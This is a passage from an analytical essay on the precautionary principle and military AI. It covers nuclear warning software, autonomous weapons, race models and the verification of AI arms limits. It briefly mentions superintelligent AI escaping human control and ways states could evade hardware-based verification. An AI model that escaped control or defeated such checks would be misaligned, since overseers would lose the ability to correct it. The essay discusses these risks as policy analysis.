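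AI in nuclear warning meets only some of these conditions. The probabilities are unreliable enough to qualify, and past false alarms make the threat realistic. If the software only saved analysts some work, a government could easily do without it. But its supporters say that it would recognise false alarms, and that benefit matters to everyone. The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable, and a warning system without AI can still lead to a mistaken nuclear war. Maximin therefore rates using AI and doing without it almost equally.

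Gardiner's principle gives better support to measures that impose little burden and do no serious harm, such as keeping simulated attacks off the computers that handle live warnings. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such cases are too easy. When a precaution imposes almost no burden and is sure to avert a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, which doesn't help us decide harder cases where the rules conflict. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions even about the core cases. It offers a handful of precautionary practices in navigation systems as a better match.

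### Correcting for neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the precautionary principle's best-known critics, but he accepts a version of it for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons to take precautions against worst-case scenarios. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Third, acting under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, differs from acting under risk, where they are known.

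Only the last reason calls for anything beyond expected value. An official who rounds a 0.5 percent chance down to zero needs precaution only to correct his calculation. He will think that deployment gains 1 unit, when in the first version of the example it loses 4 on average.

Sunstein's point about delay needs some adjustment for war. Unlike climate change, whose costs fall largely on future generations, a nuclear war could kill the leaders who failed to prevent it. But officials have a similar reason to put off precautions, because commanders see the benefits of faster software within days, while the public may not hear about a near miss in a warning centre for decades.

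### Steel's consistency test

Steel calls Manson's three parts the "tripod" and lets each vary from case to case. He puts them under a more general rule that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Without selecting a policy, this rule excludes methods of deciding that scientific uncertainty would paralyse. A ministry that refused to act until someone supplied a firm value for p would be breaking it.

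The remedy must also be proportionate to the threat. Steel defines this idea more exactly than most writers, by splitting it in two:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly.

The broad version in the table is inconsistent because it forbids both using AI and doing without it. AI might conceivably contribute to a nuclear war, but so might the lack of it, since older systems have repeatedly raised false alarms.

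The middle version does better. Separate displays slow officers down a little, but nobody has described a plausible way for them to cause a mistaken launch. If they used up several of the president's ten minutes, somebody could describe one, and this version would fail too. If removing the software also passed the test, the displays would be the more efficient precaution as long as their drawbacks were smaller than the loss of whatever the software does well.

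Steel says the precautionary principle may be unable to justify pre-emptive war, and gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend the invasion, precaution is not an argument for it. This matters in practice because governments do describe attacks as precautions. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney held that if there was even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A rule that requires action on every 1 percent chance of disaster would also have to apply to the disasters that a war might cause.

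### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

People who cannot yet tell whether an irreversible step is safe may do better to wait, even if they are not especially cautious. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares this to buying an option, because the government gives up something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974. Waiting has extra value when the outcomes are uncertain, further information may arrive, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. For example, clearing a rainforest is irreversible, while a government that leaves it standing can still clear it next year.

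The numbers from the earlier example, without the war, show how this works. Let there be a 95 percent chance that the true probability of catastrophe is 0.001 percent and a 5 percent chance that it is 1 percent. Deploying now is worth about 0.49 units on average, so a planner who looked only at expected value would go ahead. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal which probability is right, but would reduce the gain from 1 to 0.8. The planner could then deploy only in the safer case:

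value of waiting = 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.01) ≈ 0.75

Waiting is worth about 50% more than deploying at once. But if the planner learned nothing from the tests and deployed anyway, waiting would be worth only 0.29. Pausing without studying the system therefore reduces value and brings no benefit.

The military could test warning software by running it in the background for some years, without showing its output to duty officers, and counting its false alarms. This test wouldn't measure how well the software detects a real attack or how officers would respond to its warnings.

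Irreversibility can also count against waiting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions is hard to reverse, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Similarly, a country that waits too long to adopt a weapon and loses a war may not get another chance. The argument for waiting is strong for a warning centre in peacetime, which can postpone new software and reverse that decision within months. It is much weaker in Ukraine, where jamming brings down piloted drones every day.

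Deploying military AI is sometimes harder to undo than it looks. A headquarters can switch the software off, but if it has replaced a staff of two thousand with twenty people using AI, it can't quickly rebuild that staff.

### When restraint is dangerous too

The most famous objection is still the one Sunstein made in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He defines the strong form of the principle as a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He wrote that this form is "literally paralyzing", because regulation, inaction and everything in between all carry some such risk, and the rule therefore forbids them all.

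The objection that precaution can itself cause harm seems to apply especially well to military AI. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might one day follow the law of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. A country that gave up military AI might also lose to an enemy who kills far more civilians than its AI would have.

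Defenders of precaution reply that almost nobody holds the strong form. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken only mild steps, such as requiring a warning label on products with saccharin. Steel also found that delay had repeatedly led to serious harm.

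The lopsided history of environmental regulation can't show that needless precaution is usually the less harmful mistake for an army. A needless label on a sweetener does very little harm, but needless restraint in an arms race could cause a country to lose its independence.

Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis by not applying to the hardest cases. Suppose losing the war would be as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 units. Bare maximin would then recommend deployment, because deployment's one unit of convenience makes its worst outcome −999, against −1,000 for restraint. Letting so small a benefit decide between two disasters is absurd. Gardiner's conditions prevent this result because they require restraint to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it no longer does. But they leave the government without an answer.

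Sunstein's principle for catastrophes also survives, provided officials consider the worst cases on both sides. They then need the probabilities they don't have.

Steel's version of the precautionary principle handles the objections best. Its consistency test excludes rules that forbid everything and leads a government towards narrower remedies, such as limiting how many targets a drone may attack before it needs a new human order. The test may still leave the government with no consistent rule on whether to give up a whole class of weapons in the middle of an arms race.

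### Very small probabilities

Another worry is that if a large enough harm can justify action on almost no evidence, anyone can win an argument by imagining a larger harm. For example, a 1 in 100 million chance of losing a billion units is an expected loss of 10 units, which outweighs the 1-unit gain from deployment, and nobody could show that the probability is lower than that.

Manson objected to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The classic reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe in order to avoid suffering. Likewise, AI in a warning centre might conceivably start a nuclear war, but a strange flash in the atmosphere might start one that only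 AI would have prevented.

The usual solution is to require that the threat be plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this requirement goes by several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one version that applies only if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from the activity to a catastrophe. A plausible mechanism is one with scientific grounds, such as a precedent or a close analogy, but it need not be likely.

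False nuclear warnings pass this test easily, since they have happened several times. An automated clash between two navies probably passes too, because programs that react to each other have run out of control in markets. A terrorist group with enough autonomous drones to kill a million people fails for now, unless someone can explain where the group would get the drones.

Gardiner's version withstands this objection because plausibility is one of its conditions. Steel's does because its knowledge condition can be made stricter until the rule no longer contradicts itself. He warns, though, that a fixed threshold of evidence isn't enough, since the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet it too. Sunstein's version is the most vulnerable, at least where it relies on expected value, and needs a plausibility test added. None of these versions specifies exactly how much evidence is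 enough. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem, and it remains unsolved.

### Nobody can prove that a system is safe

The Wingspread statement places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and critics object that nobody can prove a negative. Statistics support the objection, because a clean record, as with crises since 1945, can only set an upper limit on the risk. Even after 3,000 nuclear crises with AI in the warning system and no mistaken launch, the chance of one could still be about 0.1 percent per crisis, and the world has had far fewer nuclear crises than that.

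But the burden of proof can require less than certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that proponents must show an activity is safe up to some threshold, whereas otherwise opponents would have to show it is harmful. Under another proposal, the two sides share the burden. Opponents present some evidence of serious danger, and proponents then supply information about the activity.

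The military could reach a threshold for parts of the problem. If the software ran in the background for about eight years (roughly 3,000 days) without a false alarm, that would be good evidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 days. The military could also plant errors in exercises to measure how often officers accept a wrong assessment.

Toxicologists usually divide a dose that was acceptable in animals by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people, which allows for what the tests leave out. A navy could do something similar. If its boats misread 1 signal in 10,000 during trials, it could allow them only those missions in which misreading 1 in 100 would be tolerable. The factor of 100 would be a rough convention here too, but using it would be better than assuming that the boats will perform as well in war as they did in trials.

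Who carries the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a risk. A company that may sell a product until others prove it harmful has a reason not to study its risks closely. The Pentagon is in a similar position, but if it had to show that human review works before expanding Maven, it would have a reason to collect and release figures on review times and rejected targets.

The objection therefore defeats only a rule that demands certainty. Gardiner, Sunstein and Steel don't demand it.

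### Dignity and the responsibility gap

Some of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons do not concern catastrophe. One is that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, because the machine cannot understand what a life is worth and treats the victim as data. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented this argument to governments in a 2013 report.

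The argument from dignity would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, so better testing could address fears of malfunction but not this objection. However, the argument gives no reason to worry about AI that advises a warning officer, since a person would still decide whether to launch.

Critics ask whether being killed by an artillery shell is any more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. The shell doesn't understand its victim either, and the gunner may never see him. Defenders of the dignity argument reply that a person at least decided to fire at that place and time. This seems a real difference, though a small one if the gunner was firing at a map square without knowing who was there.

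Another argument concerns the responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer can say she warned of its limits, and the commander can say he couldn't foresee the act. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because waging war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia makes the milder claim that AI makes accountability far more complex to assign.

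A commander can be blamed for recklessly deploying a weapon he couldn't predict, but blaming him is harder to justify when the weapon had tested well and something unforeseeable happened. The same is true when a soldier's rifle explodes, yet few people would ban rifles for that reason. Accountability can also fail without any gap in Sparrow's sense, as it did at Minab, where people took part in every step that led to the strike.

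Responsibility can also affect the odds of a catastrophe. Officers who expect to answer for a false alarm will probably check it more carefully than officers who can blame the software, so even someone who cares only about precaution has some reason to close the responsibility gap.

### Does the principle bind states at war?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk to humanity. Combined with the human right to life, this principle would oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They are writing about superintelligent AI that escapes human control, not about weapons. Extending their reasoning to AI in nuclear command would require explaining why a harm short of extinction triggers the same duty.

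Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact scope. International courts have been cautious about it even in the environmental and food-safety disputes where it is usually invoked. In 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution was part of general international law. In 2010, the International Court of Justice thought that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the approach part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. None of these rulings would stop a government from putting AI into its warning system.

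The law of war includes a limited form of the precautionary principle. In a 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that scientific uncertainty about an operation's effects on the environment doesn't excuse an army from taking precautions. The study has no matching rule for uncertainty about whether software might start a larger war.

The duty to take precautions in attack sounds like the same thing but works differently.

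| | Precautionary principle | Precautions in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Governments and regulators | Those who plan, approve or carry out an attack |
| When | Before and during the use of a technology | Before and during each attack |
| What they don't know | Whether the technology could cause serious harm | Whether the target is lawful and which civilians are nearby |
| Legal force | Disputed, especially outside environmental and health law | Binding on every party to an armed conflict |

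The duty in attack is narrower but much firmer. It gave UN investigators enough grounds to fault the United States over Minab. One of its rules looks like precaution. Under the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty in most detail, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. But the duty does not determine whether a government should buy a targeting system. It also does not cover a false alarm in a warning centre, where no attack has taken place, or a series of lawful strikes that frightens a nuclear power.

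### The Martens clause

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often rely instead on the Martens clause, which keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and the 1977 treaty repeats it in modern form.

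Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause adds. On the most modest reading, it only prevents states from arguing that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed. Others use it to choose between interpretations of existing rules. On the most ambitious reading, a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as an effective way to address fast-changing military technology, but could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to be enough on its own to outlaw a drone.

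Public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. In an earlier survey experiment, Horowitz found that Americans' opposition depended on context and that they were more supportive if the weapons would protect their own troops.

The clause supports the argument from dignity better than the argument from precaution. A lawyer can use it to argue that letting machines decide whom to kill offends the principles of humanity, however well the machines work. But it doesn't specify how much evidence of a catastrophe is enough to justify restraint, which is the question the precautionary principle is meant to settle.

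### Who has applied precaution to military AI

Human Rights Watch adapted the Rio wording to autonomous weapons during its campaign for a pre-emptive ban in the 2010s. It argued that the weapons threatened serious or irreversible damage, that their effects were scientifically uncertain, and that a ban was a cost-effective remedy. In Manson's terms, this argument is a complete version of the precautionary principle. The remedy is the argument's weak point, because opponents think a ban would greatly reduce military strength and perhaps lead to more deaths.

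Heyns asked for less in his 2013 report, calling on states to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules for them. His proposal is closer to the argument for waiting, since governments could lift a moratorium once they had learned enough. In a 2016 book chapter, the lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos examined whether environmental law's rules on prevention and precaution could help regulate the risks of increasingly autonomous weapons.

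All of them were concerned with weapons that choose their own targets. Garcia also covers decision support and nuclear command, and recommends transparency, technical safeguards and measures to build trust between states, but does not invoke the precautionary principle. Nuclear warning is arguably a better place to apply it, because the possible damage is greater, false alarms are on record, and some of the remedies, such as keeping the sensors' reports separate, would take away almost none of an army's effectiveness on the battlefield.

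## Rivalry, military advantage and verification

Most limits on military AI would make an army slower or weaker, though keeping sensor reports separate in a warning centre would not. A general who opposes these limits can fairly ask what happens if the enemy accepts none. The answer depends on how much an army gains by being the only one to deploy military AI, and on whether either side can tell what the other has done.

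### The case against holding back

A warship that detects a missile 30 seconds before impact cannot wait 40 seconds for an officer to approve each shot. Opponents of restraint expect more kinds of combat to become this fast. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare and its adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. China's army has also sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

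A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea of what speed is worth:

fighting strength = rate of effective fire × (number of units)²

If one side's drones wait for human approval and therefore hit targets a third as often as the enemy's, Lanchester's square law implies that side needs √3 times as many drones, or about 73 percent more, to match the enemy. The law assumes that every drone can find and attack every enemy drone, which rarely happens. Even if that assumption holds, an army already short of drones cannot make up for slowness with numbers. Extra drones also would not help where jamming cuts the link to the person who must approve the strike.

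Weakness can also invite an attack. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from successfully invading a neighbour and lose 15 from failing. Invading is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If the neighbour gives up autonomous drones and the invader's chance rises from 55 to 65 percent, that restraint has made invading worthwhile. The neighbour's promise does not bind the invader, who may never have signed an agreement or may have signed one and cheated.

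In a new chapter about the future, the Pentagon hedged its claim about speed, writing only that autonomous systems "may" be required. Besides warning against over-reliance on AI output, it wrote that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. In an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, it added that automation is no replacement for human thinking.

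Speed matters much less when striking a target that doesn't move than when defending a ship against a missile, because the crew can't choose how fast the missile arrives. The school in Minab was a fixed target, so the target itself didn't require anyone to approve the strike within minutes. Commanders chose the tempo of that first day because shock has military value.

### Machines that might spare civilians

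Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and not only because they lack fear and anger. In a 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that a robot can hold fire until it is sure, because it does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin thought had contributed to the Vincennes disaster. He also suggested that a robot that records what it sees might deter the soldiers beside it from committing crimes.

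Arkin's argument required only modest performance from the robots, because soldiers set a low standard. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

Arkin and colleagues proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks intended attacks against a set of constraints and blocks any that violate them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite later work suggesting that a governor could help autonomous weapons comply with the law of war, though several technical problems remain unsolved. They consider the hardest to be turning the constraints into signals that a machine can detect. For example, to apply a rule against attacking civilians, the governor would have to identify a man with a shovel as a farmer.

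If engineers solved that problem, Arkin's argument would be strong for each individual attack. But it would not address how many attacks an army makes, and a commander who wanted to kill civilians could remove the governor. An army could also get much of the benefit without autonomous weapons by letting the software block attacks that people order but not start its own. Arkin has supported a moratorium on deployment until such weapons meet legal standards, so even the best-known humanitarian defence of them is compatible with some precautionary restraint.

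### Two games

The argument about rivals is easier to assess with numbers. Two states each decide whether to deploy a new weapon. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state, and the payoffs for the other are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival refrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State deploys** | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, each state most wants both to refrain, but refraining alone is its worst outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival refrains, then

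value of refraining = 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of deploying = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Refraining from deployment is worth more to a government than deploying when p, its estimate of the probability that its rival will also refrain, is above 50 percent. If p is 40 percent, the government will deploy, because the expected value of deploying is 2.4 and that of refraining is 2.2, even though it would prefer that nobody deployed. If inspections raise p to 80 percent, refraining is worth 3.4 and deploying 2.8, so the government will refrain.

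The second game is the same except that a state that deploys alone gets 5, perhaps because it would win a war outright. The value of deploying becomes 5p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always one unit more than the value of refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states deploy and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both refrained. Inspections don't help here, because a government that knew its rival was refraining would still deploy to get 5 instead of 4.

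Much of the disagreement about restraint is over whether that payoff is closer to 3 or to 5. A general who expects autonomous forces to win quickly will choose 5, while someone who expects accidents, or expects the rival to copy those forces within a year, will choose 3. The debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, divides in a similar way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, arguing that racing brings its own risks, may gain less than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. Only the order of the payoffs matters, as that paper cautions about its own table, and nobody has measured them.

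The danger of the weapon can itself turn the second game into the first. Suppose that deployment by either side risks a catastrophe that would hit both, and subtract its expected cost, L, from every outcome in which anyone deploys. Refraining then pays if

p > 1 ÷ L

If L is 1 or less, deploying is always at least as good as refraining. If L is 2, a government should refrain when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so, and if L is 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent. But a government that is certain its rival will deploy should deploy too, however large L is, because it faces the danger either way and is better off having the weapon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar result in a race to AGI, where fear of coming second leads players to deploy however large the shared catastrophe. Warning two hostile governments about the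 danger may therefore achieve little if neither expects the other to listen.

Cooperation can hold even in the second game if the states face the same choice every year. If each looks ten years ahead, keeping an agreement earns a state 4 a year, or 40 in total. A state that cheats earns 5 a year until its rival notices and deploys, and 2 a year from then on. If that takes one year, the cheat ends up with 23. Cheating beats keeping the agreement only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven years. Inspections help because they let the rival retaliate sooner. But the general who says 5 is thinking of a cheat that wins the war before anyone notices, and in that case the threat of retaliation doesn't work.

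### Racing and safety

States also decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

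The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. For two teams that know each other's capability, these assumptions imply that

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. If the lead then grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe without giving the second team a reason to cut its own safety.

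That last result supports the argument for putting one's own country far ahead, since a close race is more dangerous in this model. But the rival's choices also affect how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

The model fits military AI only loosely. Armies add software gradually, and the first to field a targeting system does not win everything, as the first team in the model does. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. But when a rushed targeting system fails, it mostly kills people in the other country, so an army has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model do.

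Inspections may make a race safer if they show each side when the other stops, even if other knowledge of a rival makes it more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing a technology that might destroy them both, and note that the model may also apply to states. Each firm can stop at any time but can't restart. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm carries on whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped, because whichever firm stops there knows that the other will see it and follow.

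If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both can keep racing until disaster is certain, because each expects the other to continue. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is willing to stop. With little trust, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never, and somewhat faster monitoring can make the outcome worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

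The two models are compatible because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are. A useful inspection would show that a state is keeping to a limit while revealing as little as possible about its forces' capabilities.

### Why software limits are hard to check

Nuclear arms inspectors could use physical measurements to tell weapons apart, but no comparable instrument exists for neural networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how this worked under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector because their warheads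 gave off different patterns of neutrons. Researchers can study what goes on inside a neural network, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

The same autonomous weapon may be permitted or forbidden depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An inspector could determine what such a weapon is capable of but couldn't tell from the hardware how its owner will use it.

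Suppose 5 percent of a state's 1,000 drones carry forbidden software that an inspector could recognise. If the inspector examines 60 drones at random, the chance of finding at least one with the software is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But a technician could install the software on all 1,000 drones soon after the inspection, so a clean result is less reassuring than it would be for missiles, which take months to build.

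Locking the software to the hardware might slow this down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building devices into military systems that could show, for instance, that a particular drone is non-military. It identifies two weaknesses. The owner could stop the verification at any moment, which might be tolerable if both sides wanted the arrangement to last and could respond in kind. The owner could also replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war came, which would remove the limit just when it was needed.

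Large AI models are easier to monitor because training them takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking such training to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before, but only with substantial preparation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research and also suggests watching the small number of people who can advance the field. Watching them will reveal less if AI takes over more of the research.

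Neither clue helps much with a drone that recognises trucks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that governments could restrict large military models by limiting the weapons data used in them, but concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Recognition software can run on a computer small enough to fit inside the drone.

Inspectors will often have to watch something other than the software.

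| Limit | What outsiders could observe | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Radio links, staffing, records of past strikes | Approve targets in bulk or change the software later |
| A ceiling on armed drones | Factories, depots, launch vehicles | Convert civilian drones |
| No autonomous weapons in a border zone | Patrols, wreckage | Move them in during a crisis |
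| No very large military models | Data centres, chips, electricity use | Train in civilian data centres or use smaller models |

The second and third limits are the easiest to check because they concern objects and places. Unfortunately, the first is the one governments like to announce. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

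Such promises may still help. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) examines the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments announced in September. She treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and might prevent an accident from escalating. She does not count it as arms control because it has no verification or enforcement. In the first game, a modest increase in p can matter if it takes a government past 50 percent.

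### Promises that a rival could believe

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a narrower sense than most people in this debate. They imagine that the United States gets very powerful AI first, and ask how it could convince its adversaries that it won't use the AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, a frightened rival might attack before the Americans were ready.

A public promise, the obvious first step, is credible only if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and complete dominance might be worth far more than a reputation. Paying a large sum up front does not help either, because if the gain from dominance is 100, an aggressive government will willingly pay 10 to look peaceful while it waits. A rival also has to worry that a peaceful president will have a less peaceful successor.

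They think that modest steps could work if the rival is unsure about American intentions and abilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival would suffer a loss of 30 from a preventive war and 100 from domination. It has a reason to attack if it thinks domination is more than 30 percent likely. Steps that lower its estimate from 40 to 25 percent would prevent the war, even if they don't prove what America intends or can do. The steps they suggest include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow, and giving Congress more say over the use of force.

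Their more ambitious ideas would replace promises with machinery or collateral:

- Escrow: the United States would place something valuable, such as AI chips, in another country and use it remotely. If it attacked, the host could destroy the chips.
- Active shields: weapons would work only in response to an attack, or only in certain places.
- Automatic degradation: the country's own data centres or weapons would lock or shut down if sensors detected that it had struck first.

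Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and acknowledge their flaws. A country that has grown enormously rich from AI might not mind losing the chips, or might seize them back. Active shields would not reassure a rival if the rest of the arsenal had no such locks, and both sides would try to fool the sensors. An enemy who faked evidence of an American first strike could shut down American defences, which seems enough reason to reject automatic degradation for anything important. The geographical version of the shield is the most practical, because detecting a weapon's location is much easier than determining who started a war.

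Fujimoto and Benz ask scientists to develop the missing verification tools. They want rivals to agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data or logs, without exposing the rest. They also propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI. This proposal relies on the hypothesis that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in general ones, which they say researchers still have to test. The hypothesis looks doubtful for drones, whose danger depends more on their numbers and explosives than on the size of the model, but it is more plausible for systems that plan whole campaigns.

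The two researchers also acknowledge that it may be too early for AI arms control, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Inspections can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and some critics think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power. The researchers reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but doesn't remove them. Their least demanding suggestion is that each country might insist that its enemies keep humans in control, because it would rather face enemy officers than software that nobody can reason with.

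### Three earlier agreements

States have given up weapons before. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-ballistic missile systems among the successes of arms control, though the record on all three is more mixed than "success" implies. It suggests that agreements do better when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, states can check on one another, and few states need to take part.

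| Agreement | Military value of the weapon | Verifiability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Doubtful, because germs act slowly and are hard to control | Poor, with no inspection system | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Low, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers | Poor, with no inspection system | No known large-scale use |
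| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Potentially high, and disputed | Good, because satellites could see the large radars | The Soviet Union broke it and backed down, and the United States later withdrew |

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned them, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not officially acknowledge the leak until 1992. According to Fujimoto and Benz, decades of talks have failed to produce a verification system because so many governments and companies work in biology, the skills have spread around the world, and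 most of the research also has peaceful uses. Efforts to verify limits on AI face the same three problems.

The laser protocol forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distances or damage sensors, so armies kept the uses they valued most. The United States cancelled one of its own laser weapons around the time of the negotiations. The protocol has apparently held for three decades without inspectors because few commanders want to break it.

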